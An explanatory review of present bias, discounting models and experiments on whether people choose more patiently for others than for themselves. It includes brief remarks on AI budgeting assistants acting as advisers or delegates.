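# Patience in choices made for other people, and AI as a delegate

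## Impatience, present bias and choosing on someone else's behalf

Intertemporal choices are choices between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending or saving, or taking $100 now or a little more next week. People often take the smaller reward when they can have it soon, even if they had planned to wait. Fewer experiments have tested what happens when the reward goes to somebody else. People chose more patiently for another person than for themselves in some of these experiments, but equally or less patiently in others. These findings are relevant to AI assistants, which can now make choices for their users.

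### Two formulas for impatience

Most experiments on patience ask people to choose between a smaller, sooner option and a larger, later one, such as $100 today or $108 next week, and then repeat the question with other amounts and delays. The point where people switch from one option to the other shows how much extra money they require to wait, which is often a lot. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of the field, cites a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler that used hypothetical sums. The median return people wanted was 20 to 30 percent a year for waits of three to five years, but 40 to 345 percent a year for a wait of one month, depending on the sum.

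So impatience per unit of time falls as the delay grows. Psychologists capture this with the hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D the delay, V what the delayed reward is worth today, and k the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. If k is 0.015 per day, the $108 in seven days is worth 108 / 1.105, or $97.74, so the person takes the $100. If both payments come thirty days later, the $100 is worth $68.97 and the $108 is worth $69.45, so the person prefers to wait for the $108. The choice changes even though k has not, because the extra week reduces the value by a smaller proportion when both payments are further away.

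The older model in economics, exponential discounting, cannot produce that flip. Each period of delay multiplies value by the same factor δ, so a week's delay reduces value by the same proportion whether it starts now or next year. Even slight daily impatience also compounds into an implausibly steep yearly discount. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate in *Present Bias* that an exponential discounter who cares 1 percent more about today than tomorrow would give a year from now a weight of only 0.026 relative to today. By the same arithmetic, anyone who turns down $108 next week for $100 today would value a dollar a year away at less than two cents.

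Economists' usual repair is to keep δ and add one more parameter, β:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The u terms stand for utility, roughly the enjoyment felt in each period, starting with the present. Utility in any later period is multiplied by β once, however far off it is, and by δ for each period of delay. When β = 1, there is no present bias and the formula is the same as the exponential model; a lower β means more bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used the formula in 1968 to model concern for other people, specifically how one generation values the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person whose later selves will not keep to the earlier self's plans.

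Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between $100 today and $108 next week, and would spend the money the day they received it. Ana has β = 0.91 and Ben has β = 0.97. Both have δ = 1, so only β discounts the later payment.

- Ana values waiting at 0.91 × 108 = 98.3, which is less than 100, so she takes the $100.
- Ben values waiting at 0.97 × 108 = 104.8, so he waits.
- Asked a month ahead, both wait. Neither payment is immediate any more, so β marks down both of them and cancels out. Ana compares 91.0 with 98.3, Ben 97.0 with 104.8.

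The threshold for β is 100/108, or about 0.926. Ana plans to wait but, on the day, does not. If Ben chose for her on the day and weighed her money as he weighs his own, she would get what she had planned.

The choice of formula affects what an experiment can find. A single k combines general impatience with present bias, so it cannot separate the two. If both payments are in the future, β drops out of the β–δ formula, and the experiment cannot show whether people are less present-biased when choosing for others. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the β–δ formula is closer to the psychology because most inconsistency over time seems to involve the present, but they concede that little evidence compares the two formulas directly.

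### How large the bias is

The best overall estimates come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which pooled 86 studies. For money, β is 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. For non-monetary rewards, β is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for unpleasant work is stronger than for money and weaker than for things people consume.

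In the choice between $100 now and $108 later, a β of 0.938 makes the $108 worth about $101.30, so the average person would narrowly prefer to wait. At the lower end of the interval, the $108 is worth about $97.70, so they would take the $100. At a β of 0.750, a later reward has to be a third larger to match an immediate one.

Individual estimates vary around these averages. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, covered 62 papers. Of its estimates for money, 57 percent showed present bias, 36 percent showed none and 7 percent showed the reverse. Its corrected average for money was 0.87, so the larger collection of studies has moved the figure towards 1. The gap between money and other rewards is also less certain than it appears from the two headline numbers. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*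 (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covered only experiments in which people divide a budget between dates. Reward type was the main source of variation there too, but its effect weakened after correction for selective reporting.

Choices about money are likely to show present bias only weakly, because the bias concerns when people enjoy things, and a person with savings or a credit card need not spend $100 on the day it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that unless participants are short of cash, their time preferences should not affect how they choose between payments on different dates, and they should simply take the best return on offer. Many participants don't, and O'Donoghue and Rabin call it an open question what those people are doing. Ericson and Laibson describe a clearer test with juice, in which thirsty people strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one in five minutes, but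 were much more patient when choosing between drinks 20 and 25 minutes away.

Many experiments on choosing for others use money. If people show little present bias about their own money, someone who chooses for them has little bias to remove, and a null result would not be evidence about food or work. Cheung (2024) concludes in *Time preference* that no method of measuring time preferences is yet a gold standard.

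### Planner and doer

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) modelled a person as both a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a doer, who cares only about the present. The two coexist but have different interests, like an employer and an employee. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017) that the planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is mentally taxing, or through rules that narrow the doer's options, such as keeping no alcohol at home.

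The terms are best read as describing one person at two times, when deciding in advance and when acting with temptation at hand. This section does not assume that the brain contains two agents. Ericson and Laibson trace the idea to Adam Smith, who in 1759 set the passions against an inner spectator who "does not feel the solicitations of our present appetites." Another person is more literally a spectator, since Ben does not feel Ana's thirst. Experiments can test whether this makes people more patient when choosing for others. In *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, Kölle and Wenner (2023) found present bias in people's choices about their own work but not in their choices on behalf of others.

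How much help the planner looks for depends on whether she foresees her own present bias, as a sophisticated person does and a naive one does not. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example in which anything later than today counts for half its value (β = 0.5, δ = 1). An OK film today is worth 6, a good one next week 10, and a great one in two weeks 16. The naive viewer plans to wait for the great film, since half of 16 is 8, which beats 6. But a week later the good film is worth 10 to him and the great one still only 8, so he watches the good one. The sophisticated viewer knows she wouldn't hold out for the great film, and the good one is worth only 5 to her today, so she watches the OK film, the worst of the three. She would do better if a friend held her ticket until the great film was showing.

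Naive people won't ask for such a friend, and naivety seems common. In an experiment with tedious tasks that Ericson and Laibson review, participants had a β of about 0.8 but predicted their own future choices as if β were close to 1. In another experiment, people forecast other participants' procrastination much more accurately than their own.

Taking the smaller, earlier sum can still be the right choice. Someone whose rent is due on Friday has good reason to take $100 today, and so does someone who doubts that the $108 will arrive. Ericson and Laibson avoid the word "bias" for the general pattern because it implies that the behaviour is a mistake. If a woman plans to save next month and then spends the money, we cannot tell from her choices alone whether saving would have left her better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge by her long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1 and,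 in effect, favouring her plan to save. Other economists refuse to overrule any choice a person makes, and accept that they will sometimes be unable to rank two outcomes.

The long-run standard is a reasonable benchmark for Ana, who did plan to wait, but it is a poor reason to push patience on everyone. A person with a low δ and no present bias may want the $100 today and have wanted it just as much a month ago, so taking it wouldn't break any earlier plan. Making her wait would be paternalism, which means choosing what one thinks is good for a person rather than what that person would choose.

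### Four tasks that studies mix up

"Deciding for others" can refer to several tasks. Suppose Ben knows Ana well, expects her to take the $100, and thinks she would be better off waiting.

- Choosing for Ana: Ben picks and Ana lives with the result. He picks the $108.
- Advising Ana: Ben recommends the $108, and Ana still decides. She may well take the $100 anyway.
- Predicting Ana's choice: Ben says what she will do, which is take the $100. This task has a right answer, and an experimenter can pay him for accuracy.
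- Answering from Ana's perspective: Ben imagines being Ana and replies as she would, so again $100. Often nobody checks the reply against a real Ana, and in some studies she is an imaginary person.

Ben holds the same beliefs throughout, but he looks patient in the first two tasks and impatient in the others. The wording of the instructions may therefore explain why an experiment finds a gap between "self" and "other", and two experiments with opposite results may be consistent with each other.

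In *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making*, Tunney and Ziegler (2015) reviewed evidence that people often, though not always, choose something for another person that the other person would not have chosen. This is a problem for legal surrogates, such as relatives of an incapacitated patient, whose duty under the "substituted judgment" standard is to choose as the patient would have. Not knowing what the other person wants only partly explains these mismatches. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* describes experiments in which Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich tracked surrogates' mouse movements. Surrogates could learn what recipients liked but did not always choose it for them, and the cursor often drifted towards the option the surrogate personally wanted before turning to the recipient's favourite.

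The same distinctions apply to software. An AI adviser makes recommendations and leaves the decision to the user, while an AI delegate decides and acts for the user. A budgeting assistant that suggests putting $200 into savings on payday is an adviser, but it becomes a delegate if it has authority to move the money. With an adviser, Ana's doer still makes the final decision and can ignore the suggestion when tempted. A delegate acts unless Ana steps in, so any patience or impatience in its choices directly affects her bank balance.

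Both kinds of system also need to estimate what Ana wants, and the estimate depends on the evidence they use. Her past purchases show what the doer chose, while her stated goals come from the planner, who may be naive about what she will want on the day.

Experiments on people are only indirect evidence about AI delegates, and their results are mixed. Few studies have tested AI delegates directly. It is still unclear whether an AI delegate tends to favour its user's long-run plans over her momentary wishes, and whether users want it to.

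## Theories of why people might choose more patiently for others

Suppose Ana chooses $100 today over $108 next week for herself, but makes the opposite choice for Ben. There are at least five possible reasons why she is more patient for him. Her present bias may apply only to her own pleasures. She may not feel his craving for the money. Ben may seem remote to her, so a week's wait for him seems short. She may believe he would rather wait, or she may think waiting is good for him whatever he wants.

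More than one of these theories could be true. They make different predictions about when the gap will grow, shrink or reverse, so an experiment can in principle tell them apart.

### Present bias that stops at oneself

The simplest explanation for the gap is that β, the extra discount on anything not immediate, applies only to the chooser's own consumption. When Ana chooses for Ben, she has nothing to enjoy today under either option, so only δ affects her choice.

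If Ana's β is 0.91 and δ is 1, and people again spend the money on the day it arrives, she needs at least 100/0.91, or $109.89, next week to give up $100 today. When she chooses for Ben, anything over $100 is enough. If both payments move a month into the future, β also cancels out of Ana's choice for herself, so she will wait for anything over $100 and the $9.89 gap falls to zero. If people are still more patient for others when both options are delayed, this account cannot be the whole explanation.

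The present-bias explanation also predicts that a chooser with no present bias (β = 1) will be equally patient for herself and for someone else, and that it won't matter whether the other person is a friend or a stranger. The gap should appear for costs as well as rewards, since a present-biased person puts off her own tedious work but has no such reason to put off someone else's. Kölle and Wenner's results on work fit this prediction.

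The delay test works only if the experimenter sets the amounts so that a fair share of people still take the smaller sum when both payments are a month away. Otherwise, almost everyone may wait for the $108, whoever receives it, and the gap between choices for oneself and for others will disappear for that reason alone.

### Not feeling the other person's craving

The β–δ formula doesn't explain why people would discount the future only when choosing for themselves, but a theory about feelings might. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributed impulsive behaviour to "visceral factors" such as hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, anger and drug craving. These states usually feel bad, and they make whatever would relieve them more attractive. People respond strongly to the states they feel now, but give too little weight to those they will feel later and those other people are feeling.

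One of Loewenstein's examples is a 1984 study of pregnant women's decisions about anaesthesia. Most said in advance that they wanted to avoid it, and most changed their minds after labour began, including women who had given birth before. Loewenstein argued that if steep discounting of the future were the cause, at least some women should have changed their minds as labour approached, but none did until it started.

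He wrote the value of a good as v(x, a, t), where x is what the person consumes, a is the strength of the visceral factor and t is the delay. Take someone who, at an ordinary level of hunger a, is indifferent between a small meal x now and a larger meal x* later:

v(x, a, 0) = v(x*, a, t)

If her hunger rises to a* at both times, she prefers the small meal now:

v(x, a*, 0) > v(x*, a*, t)

Ana will be just as hungry later, but the hunger she feels now influences her more. When she chooses for Ben, she gives his hunger little weight, so she chooses roughly as if *a* were low, which makes her more patient.

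Loewenstein expected a hungry person to be short-sighted when choosing between food now and food later. He thought she would probably choose like anyone else between money now and money later, if she couldn't buy food with it, and perhaps also between food tomorrow and food the day after. So if the affect account is right, the gap between choices for oneself and choices for others should be large for a slice of cake, small for a bank transfer, and small or absent when both options are delayed. An equally large gap for cake and bank transfers would count against the account.

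Delaying both options therefore won't distinguish the affect explanation from the β explanation, but varying hunger could. β is a fixed parameter, so it should be the same before and after lunch. Loewenstein also proposed that people who feel a visceral factor such as hunger tend to imagine that others feel it too, so skipping lunch should make Ana less patient when she chooses food for Ben as well as for herself.

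Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, added closeness to the explanation. If people empathise more with those close to them, the gap in patience between choosing for others and choosing for oneself should be widest for strangers and narrowest for close family and best friends. They measured closeness by genetic relatedness, which is 0.5 for a parent or sibling, 0.25 for an aunt or nephew, 0.125 for a cousin, and 0 for both a stranger and a best friend. Comparing the stranger with the best friend helps show whether familiarity matters apart from family ties. Ziegler and Tunney expected the gap to vary with closeness only for rewards, because people would not choose pain or loss for those close to them.

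Their questions asked whether "your cousin", for example, *should* take a sum now or wait for $1,000. That wording invites a judgement about what is right for the cousin, so paternalism could produce the same answers.

### Psychological distance

Construal level theory is a more general account of how people think about distant things. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, define psychological distance as the feeling that something is far from oneself, here and now. Things can be distant in time, in space, socially (because they concern other people) or in likelihood. As distance grows, people think more abstractly, keeping the central features and dropping the incidental ones. For example, they might think of "playing ball" as "having fun", which leaves out the ball.

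Trope and Liberman argue that people think about distant things abstractly because abstract descriptions are more likely to stay accurate. For example, someone who plans to email a friend next month may lose her internet connection but can still keep the goal of contacting the friend. They think people overextend this habit to cases where they already know the details. Students may know which room a guest lecture will be in, yet the theory predicts that they will ignore the quality of the room if the lecture is far off in time or space, unlikely to happen, or planned for someone else.

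Abstract thinking might make people more patient by drawing their attention to the high-level features of a choice. Trope and Liberman treat a feature as high-level if other features depend on it. The location of a lecture matters only if the topic is interesting, whereas the topic matters wherever the lecture takes place. Similarly, the amount of a reward is high-level and the delay is low-level, because the delay matters only if there is a reward to wait for. If Ana thinks about Ben's choice abstractly, she should notice that $108 is more than $100 and think less about the week's wait. *Transcending Temptation Through Abstraction*, a review inspired by the theory, links abstract thinking to self-control in a similar way, on the grounds that it picks out what matters to a person's goals.

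On this account, people should be more patient for a friend than for themselves, and more patient still for a stranger. They should also choose for their future selves much as they choose for other people, because both are distant from the present self. If people were equally patient for best friends and strangers, or no more patient for either than for themselves, that would be evidence against the account.

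In *Distance From a Distance*, Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2013) proposed a version that applies more directly to delay. They argued that any kind of distance makes people less sensitive to further distance, much as people can feel the difference between one pound and two but not between 35 and 36. In the hyperbolic formula, this is like shrinking D. With a k of 0.015 per day, as before, Ana would not wait seven days for the $108. If Ben's week feels to her like five days, the $108 is worth 108/1.075, or $100.47, and she waits. An experimenter who puts the true seven days into the formula would record a lower k, even though only the felt delay changed.

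Their experiments tested the idea without asking anyone to choose for another person. In one, 49 New York University students rated how long two years felt as the gap between elections for a research group's chair. The average rating was 3.96 on a seven-point scale when the group was at their own university and 3.33 when it was at Columbia. In a follow-up with 95 students, social distance made time feel shorter but did not make a sum of money feel smaller, although the evidence for that contrast was borderline (p = 0.06).

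Another experiment offered 90 people in the New York area a choice of lottery prize, either $50 at once or $65 about three months later. Forty-nine percent chose the $65 when the bank holding the prize was in New York, compared with 71 percent when it was in Los Angeles. They could access the prize online in both cases, so only the bank's location differed. The result suggests that distance can affect patience even when people choose for themselves, but the sample was small and the p-value was 0.031.

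The link between distance and abstraction has since done badly in a much larger test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between abstract descriptions of everyday actions (roughly, why people do them) and concrete ones (roughly, how people do them). The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that distance led people to choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

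- Time: 0.08, against 0.92 in the original study.
- Space: 0.04, against 0.55 in the original study.
- Likelihood: 0.03.
- Social distance: −0.27, the opposite of the prediction.

The negative social effect appears to come from the questionnaire. Its abstract answers tended to be more flattering, and people chose flattering answers more often for someone close to them. After Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect was 0.006, which is practically zero. Participants did notice the differences in distance, so a weak manipulation does not explain why the experiments failed. Earlier studies were also far too small to detect effects of this size. Their median sample was 70, while detecting the effect of time with 80 percent probability would take about 4,900 participants.

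Calderon and colleagues did not measure patience. People might still be more patient for a stranger because the stranger's delay feels shorter, as Maglio and colleagues suggest. But if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstract thinking is unlikely to explain a sizeable gap between people's patience for themselves and for others.

### Separating affect from distance

The affect and distance accounts are easy to confuse because both predict more patience for strangers than for friends. They also make similar predictions about the future self. Loewenstein wrote that people stand in the same relation to others as their current self does to their future self. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* builds on his theory and attributes impatience to people's difficulty empathising with their own future feelings of reward.

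The β account predicts the same thing here, because β cancels out when Ana chooses between two payments for her future self. If people treat their future selves much as they treat others, the finding supports all three accounts and doesn't show which is right.

A better design would vary craving and distance separately. Ana could choose between money or snacks now and more later, for herself and for a stranger at her own university or a distant one. If the affect account is right, the difference in patience between her choices for herself and for the stranger should be larger for snacks than for money. The stranger's location should matter little, because she doesn't feel a nearby stranger's hunger either. The distance account predicts that she will choose more patiently for the distant stranger than for the nearby one, with both money and snacks.

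Half the choosers could also skip lunch. If hungry choosers were less patient when choosing snacks for the stranger, that would support the affect explanation, since hunger does not change how distant the stranger is. The snacks should stay in the same place throughout. Loewenstein argued that the sight and smell of food provoke craving, so moving the food away would change both craving and distance.

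The accounts also differ in what they predict if both of the stranger's options are delayed. Under the β account, Ana's choices for the stranger should stay the same, because β never applied to them. The affect account also gives little reason to expect a change. Under the distance account, she should become somewhat more patient, although each added distance should matter less than the one before.

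### What the other person wants, and what is good for them

Ana may be trying to choose as Ben would, a possibility the accounts so far leave out. Her choice would then depend on what she believes about him. In *(Im)patience by Proxy*, de Oliveira (2020) formalized this for a task in which people divide tedious work between today and a session six weeks later. Because the work is unpleasant, the more patient choice is to do more of it today.

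The chooser minimises the total burden C:

C = m_N^γ + δ^t m_L^γ, where m_N + m_L/R = 60

Here m_N is the number of minutes worked now, m_L the number worked later, and R the number of later minutes that each minute of work now saves. A γ above 1 means each extra minute is more tiring than the last, and δ^t is the weight on later work. When Ana chooses benevolently for Ben, she replaces her own δ with the one she believes he has.

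If R = 1 and γ = 2, the solution is m_N = 60w/(1 + w), where w = δ^t. If Ana gives later work full weight (w = 1), she assigns herself 30 minutes now and 30 later. If she believes that Ben's w is 0.8, she assigns him 26.7 minutes now and 33.3 later. If his w is actually 1, she has been less patient with his time than he would have been, despite meaning well.

The benevolence account can explain a gap in either direction, because it predicts that people will choose more or less patiently for others depending on how patient they believe others are. The direction of the gap alone therefore can't disprove the account, and an experiment also has to measure beliefs. If the average gap remains after choosers learn what recipients want, that is evidence against simple benevolence. Ana may still choose differently for Ben than for herself once she knows his wishes, because their tastes may differ,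 but such differences should average out in a group where everyone chooses both for themselves and for another member.

A paternalistic Ana might also believe that Ben's w is 0.8, but give him 30 minutes or more now because she thinks he procrastinates too much. De Oliveira distinguishes the two motives by how people respond to information, which should correct a mistaken benevolent choice but not change a paternalistic one. Ziegler and Tunney give the everyday example of paternalistic parents who smoke but would not encourage their children to.

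But information can fail to change choices for other reasons. De Oliveira's choosers saw only how patient the recipient claimed to be, and they may have doubted the claim or not known how to use it. Researchers could distinguish benevolence from paternalism more directly by paying Ana to predict Ben's choice accurately and then asking her to choose for him. If she is benevolent, her choice should match her prediction, but if she is paternalistic, it should be more patient whenever she thinks the choice she predicts is too impatient.

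The benevolence and affect explanations can also combine. *The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective* argues that people need to understand someone's emotions well to choose on that person's behalf. If Ana underestimates Ben's hunger, she may believe that he would rather wait, and telling her that he wouldn't should change her choice. But if she already knows what he wants and overrides it because his hunger doesn't move her, telling her again will have little effect.

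De Oliveira also considered malevolence and indifference as motives. A malevolent chooser would try to maximize the recipient's burden, while an indifferent one would leave the default in place or choose at random. Indifference could be mistaken for patience because random answers push choices towards an even split, which looks patient compared with usually taking the money now.

### The predictions side by side

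In this table, the gap means greater patience for another person than for oneself. In choices about work, this means assigning more work to the present for the other person than for oneself. The entries for affect and distance apply when the chooser is not just trying to match the recipient's wishes.

| Account | Immediate or delayed options | Stranger or friend | Rewards or costs | Information about the recipient's wishes |
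|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own present bias | Gap only if one option is immediate | Same gap | Gap for both | No effect |
| Affect | Gap mainly if one option is immediate | Wider for strangers | Widest for tempting rewards, small for money; uncertain for costs | Little effect |
| Distance | Gap narrows with delay but need not vanish | Wider for strangers | Gap for both | Little effect |
| Benevolence | Depends on beliefs | Smaller for friends, if the chooser knows them better | Either direction for both, depending on beliefs | Average gap closes |
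| Paternalism | Gap wherever the chooser expects too little patience | No clear prediction | Gap for both | Gap remains |

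## Experiments with money now or later

Many experiments on patience for other people use money, because an experimenter can set the amounts and delays exactly and offer every recipient the same thing. Some of these experiments found that people wait longer with someone else's money than with their own, some found no difference, and a few found that they are less patient. Several of the differences were small, regardless of direction.

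### More patience for others

Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy published four experiments in 2008, including one with a deferred lottery prize. Shapiro (2010), in *Discounting for You, Me and We*, interprets these as showing that people's time preferences for others today resemble those for their own future selves, as the β, affect and distance accounts all predict.

Shapiro measured the discounting itself, with real payments. He recruited 176 members of a microfinance cooperative in Ahmedabad, India, 87 percent of them women. They chose between a fixed sum of 10 to 100 rupees and a somewhat larger one that came one or four weeks later. (A hundred rupees was then about two US dollars, not a trivial amount for them.) The smaller sum was available immediately in half the questions, and both sums were delayed in the rest. Everyone answered the same eight questions in four settings: for themselves,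 for a randomly assigned partner, jointly with that partner, and in a group of four whose decision applied to all its members. Shapiro then drew one question at random and paid people according to the answer.

His main measure was the weekly discount factor, which is what a rupee next week is worth today. It averaged 0.81 for people's own money and 0.83 for their partner's. At those rates, someone would want about 123 rupees next week to give up 100 today, but would accept about 120 on their partner's behalf. The 0.02 gap is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and was significant only at the 10 percent level. Groups of four showed a clearer gap of 0.035.

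Individual misses were much larger than the small average gap. The discount factor people applied to their partner's money differed from the one the partner applied to it by an average of 0.11, ignoring direction, which is more than five times the average gain in patience.

The groups of four need a separate explanation, since their members were deciding about their own money too. Shapiro's is that each member has a present bias about her own money but not about anyone else's, so the bias counts for less as the group grows. Take Ana, with her β of 0.91 and δ of 1, and suppose she cares half as much about each other member's dollar as about her own. If n is the number of other members, she will give up $100 each today for $X each next week when

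(0.91 + 0.5n) × X > (1 + 0.5n) × 100

She needs at least $109.89 alone, $106.38 with one partner, and $103.73 in a group of four. So she would refuse the $108 alone but accept it in a pair, even though her own impatience hasn't changed.

On 10 percent of questions, pairs chose more patiently than either member had chosen alone. Persuasion by the most patient member, a simpler explanation, would not produce this result. It happened on 18 percent of questions in pairs whose members were, on average, more patient for their partners than for themselves, and on 5 percent in the other pairs. Shapiro interprets the difference as support for his model, but the support is weaker than it looks. If a pair's members happened to answer impatiently for themselves, the pair would be more likely to be placed in the first group, and its joint decision would also be more likely to exceed both members' own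 choices in patience.

In *Discounting for Personal and Social Payments*, Howard (2013) found a much larger gap, but the recipient was a charity. Undergraduates at Ohio State University picked the charity they most wanted to support from a list of seven. They then chose between $100 in one week and up to $132.50 in 14 weeks, once for themselves and once as an anonymous donation. Each participant had a 1 in 12 chance of having one of their choices carried out.

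The students also chose between lotteries so that Howard could estimate how much less each extra dollar was worth to them. Someone who values a second $100 less than the first needs a larger premium to wait, so a discount rate calculated from dollars alone would overstate her impatience. Howard used the estimate to correct for this. In a model without further controls, the annual discount rate was 37.5 percent for personal payments and 19.9 percent for donations. Across his models, the rate for donations was 12.3 to 17.6 percentage points lower than the rate for personal payments, a reduction of between a third and a half.

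Both of Howard's payments were at least a week away, so β cancels out and present bias can't explain the result. The students' answers about charities also weren't noticeably less consistent, as they might have been if the students had cared less about those questions. But a charity doesn't wait for money the way a person does, and Howard told most participants that these charities typically received about $5,000 a week anyway. A donor who wants to do the most good therefore has an obvious reason to pick the larger donation, so the result tells us little about how the same student would choose for a roommate.

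### Relatives, best friends and strangers

Ziegler and Tunney's experiment, which tested several kinds of recipient, is often cited as showing that patience grows with distance. They recruited 70 undergraduates aged 18 to 21, 61 of them women, at the universities of Nottingham and Lincoln. Each student answered 450 questions about whether someone should accept a sum now or wait for $1,000. All the money was hypothetical. The questions combined 15 immediate sums, from $1 to $1,000, with six delays, from a week to five years, and five degrees of relatedness, including oneself. They appeared in random order, so a question about an aunt could follow one about a stranger. Ziegler and Tunney then estimated a k for each student at each degree of relatedness.

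Their title says that decisions become less impulsive the further away people are on the family tree. Whether the data show that depends on who stands at the far end, because a best friend and a stranger both have a relatedness of zero. The paper analyses the data in three ways:

- With best friends and strangers averaged together, there was no linear trend. There was a curved one (p < 0.05), with an effect size of 0.08.
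- With only best friends at zero, there was again a curve (p < 0.05, effect size 0.06) and no linear trend.
- With only strangers at zero, there was a linear trend (p < 0.01) and no curve.

The printed effect size for the linear trend is 0.91, which would be enormous and is almost certainly an error. The test statistic, F(1, 68) = 6.81, gives an effect size of 6.81 / (6.81 + 68), or 0.09, and the same calculation reproduces the other two printed effect sizes. The well-known linear trend is therefore about as modest as the curves.

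The result also depends on the answers about strangers. Students treated best friends much as they treated themselves, although a best friend is no more closely related to them than a stranger is. Felt closeness therefore explains the answers better than genetic relatedness does. But that conclusion rests on fairly thin data. Each student answered 450 questions, or 90 for each of the five degrees of relatedness. If the experimenters split the 90 for unrelated people evenly, only 45 were about a stranger and 45 about a best friend. The paper compares trends across all five degrees and does not report a direct test of the difference between strangers and best friends.

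### No difference, or less patience

Other experiments found no difference between choices made for oneself and for others. Weatherly and Ruthig (2013) reported that people discounted delayed rewards equally steeply in both cases. Sharma and Khan (2022) also found no significant difference, in a study that also looked at whether it matters if a delay is shown as a calendar date or a length of time.

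Married couples are a useful case because spouses are close, know a lot about each other and often share their money. Rong, Gnagey and Grijalva published an experiment on couples in 2018. According to de Oliveira, it found that people made slightly more patient decisions for their spouse than for themselves, but the difference was not significant. Weber State University, where two of the three worked, announced in a press release, *WSU Economists Find Generosity on Behalf of Others*, that people are more willing to save for others than for themselves. The two descriptions may refer to different comparisons, but the comparison with the spouse does not support the headline.

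Yang and Carlsson (2021), in *Are People More Patient with Their Spouse's Money?*, ran a field experiment with couples in rural China. They asked people to choose for themselves, to choose for their spouse and to predict what their spouse would choose. People's choices for their spouse were close to their choices for themselves. But men, unlike women, chose more patiently for their spouse than they predicted their spouse would choose, particularly when both payments were in the future.

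This comes close to testing whether choices are benevolent or paternalistic, and the men's choices look paternalistic. They may have thought waiting was good for their wives. But they may have just applied their own preferences without any view about what was good for anyone, which would explain why their choices for themselves and their wives looked alike.

Two other papers report less patience for others. *Time preferences in decisions for others* (2021), a short article in *Economics Letters*, compared people's decisions for themselves with their decisions on behalf of others, and found that they were more impatient when their choices affected other people's payoffs. More altruistic participants were also more impatient for others. This makes sense if altruists think of early payment as a favour, or believe that the recipient wants the money soon, even though waiting would bring the recipient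 a larger sum. The benevolence account allows for this.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2019), in *Making decisions for oneself and others*, expected people to be more patient when choosing for strangers, but found that they were less patient. They asked students at two Chinese universities to choose between a sum of money now and a sum 1 to 50 percent larger two or four weeks later. Each student chose for themselves, for an intimate friend and for a stranger. The students received small gifts for taking part.

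Wang and colleagues had selected the students based on their regulatory focus, the kind of goal a person habitually attends to. People with a promotion focus think mostly about hopes and possible gains, while those with a prevention focus think about duties and what could go wrong. The table gives the percentage of choices for the immediate sum.

| Students | For self | For an intimate friend | For a stranger |
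|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 46 | 53 |
| Prevention focus | 38 | 45 | 51 |
| Promotion focus | 55 | 48 | 55 |

The overall difference between the three recipients was significant, with an effect size of 0.07, similar in size to Ziegler and Tunney's but in the opposite direction. Only students with a prevention focus chose the immediate sum more often for strangers than for themselves. Those with a promotion focus chose it equally often for both.

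Wang and colleagues propose that deciding for a stranger gives people a promotion focus, which makes them take money sooner. In a second group of 86 students, those who decided for a stranger scored higher on promotion focus afterwards than those who decided for themselves. A third group of 66 students wrote about either their hopes or their duties before choosing. Those who wrote about hopes took the immediate sum 56 percent of the time, against 40 percent for those who wrote about duties.

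Each step has some evidence, but no single experiment tested the whole chain. The 86 students in the first step were deciding about dilemmas in romantic relationships, and people may think differently about those than about a choice between two payments. The second step also contradicted Wang and colleagues' prediction that a promotion focus would favour the larger, later sum. They therefore fitted the explanation to the results afterwards, and it needs a new test.

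### Gains and losses

Almost all of these experiments offered people gains, but Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) also tested losses in *Asymmetry between gains and losses*. Forty-three Chinese students made 288 choices between 10 yuan now and 10.5 to 30 yuan in 7, 14 or 30 days, for themselves or for another person. Half the choices involved gains and half involved losses.

With gains, the students took the immediate option about equally often for themselves and for the other person, but with losses they took it more often for themselves. Losing 10 yuan today instead of 15 next week is the patient choice, because it means accepting a loss now to avoid a larger one later. The students were therefore less patient with losses when choosing for the other person than when choosing for themselves.

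The own-present-bias account predicts the opposite, that Ana would put off her own losses but not Ben's. One possible reason is that people dislike being responsible for a loss that someone else suffers straight away, and postponing it makes the decision feel less harsh. If so, a chooser could be quite patient with other people's income and still handle those people's bills badly. However, this is a single experiment with a small sample.

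### Distance, stakes and wording

Social distance predicts the results less well than the theory suggests it should. Some findings support the theory. Ziegler and Tunney found the most patience for strangers, and Shapiro's gap was smaller between people who already knew each other. *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing* (2024) also reports that people chose the larger, later reward more often when social distance was greater, although other kinds of distance had inconsistent effects. But Wang and colleagues found the least patience for strangers, and the results of *The Influence of Social Distance on Temporal Discounting*, a student thesis, went against its prediction that patience would increase with distance.

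In both Wang's study and Ziegler and Tunney's, people chose for a friend roughly as they would for themselves, but departed from their own choices for a stranger. The spouse results fit this pattern. So closeness may determine whether people depart from their own preferences, but not in which direction. People know little about a stranger and may choose whatever seems sensible or kind in the circumstances, or may answer less carefully. The prevention-focused students took the immediate sum for strangers 51 percent of the time, about what choosing at random would produce.

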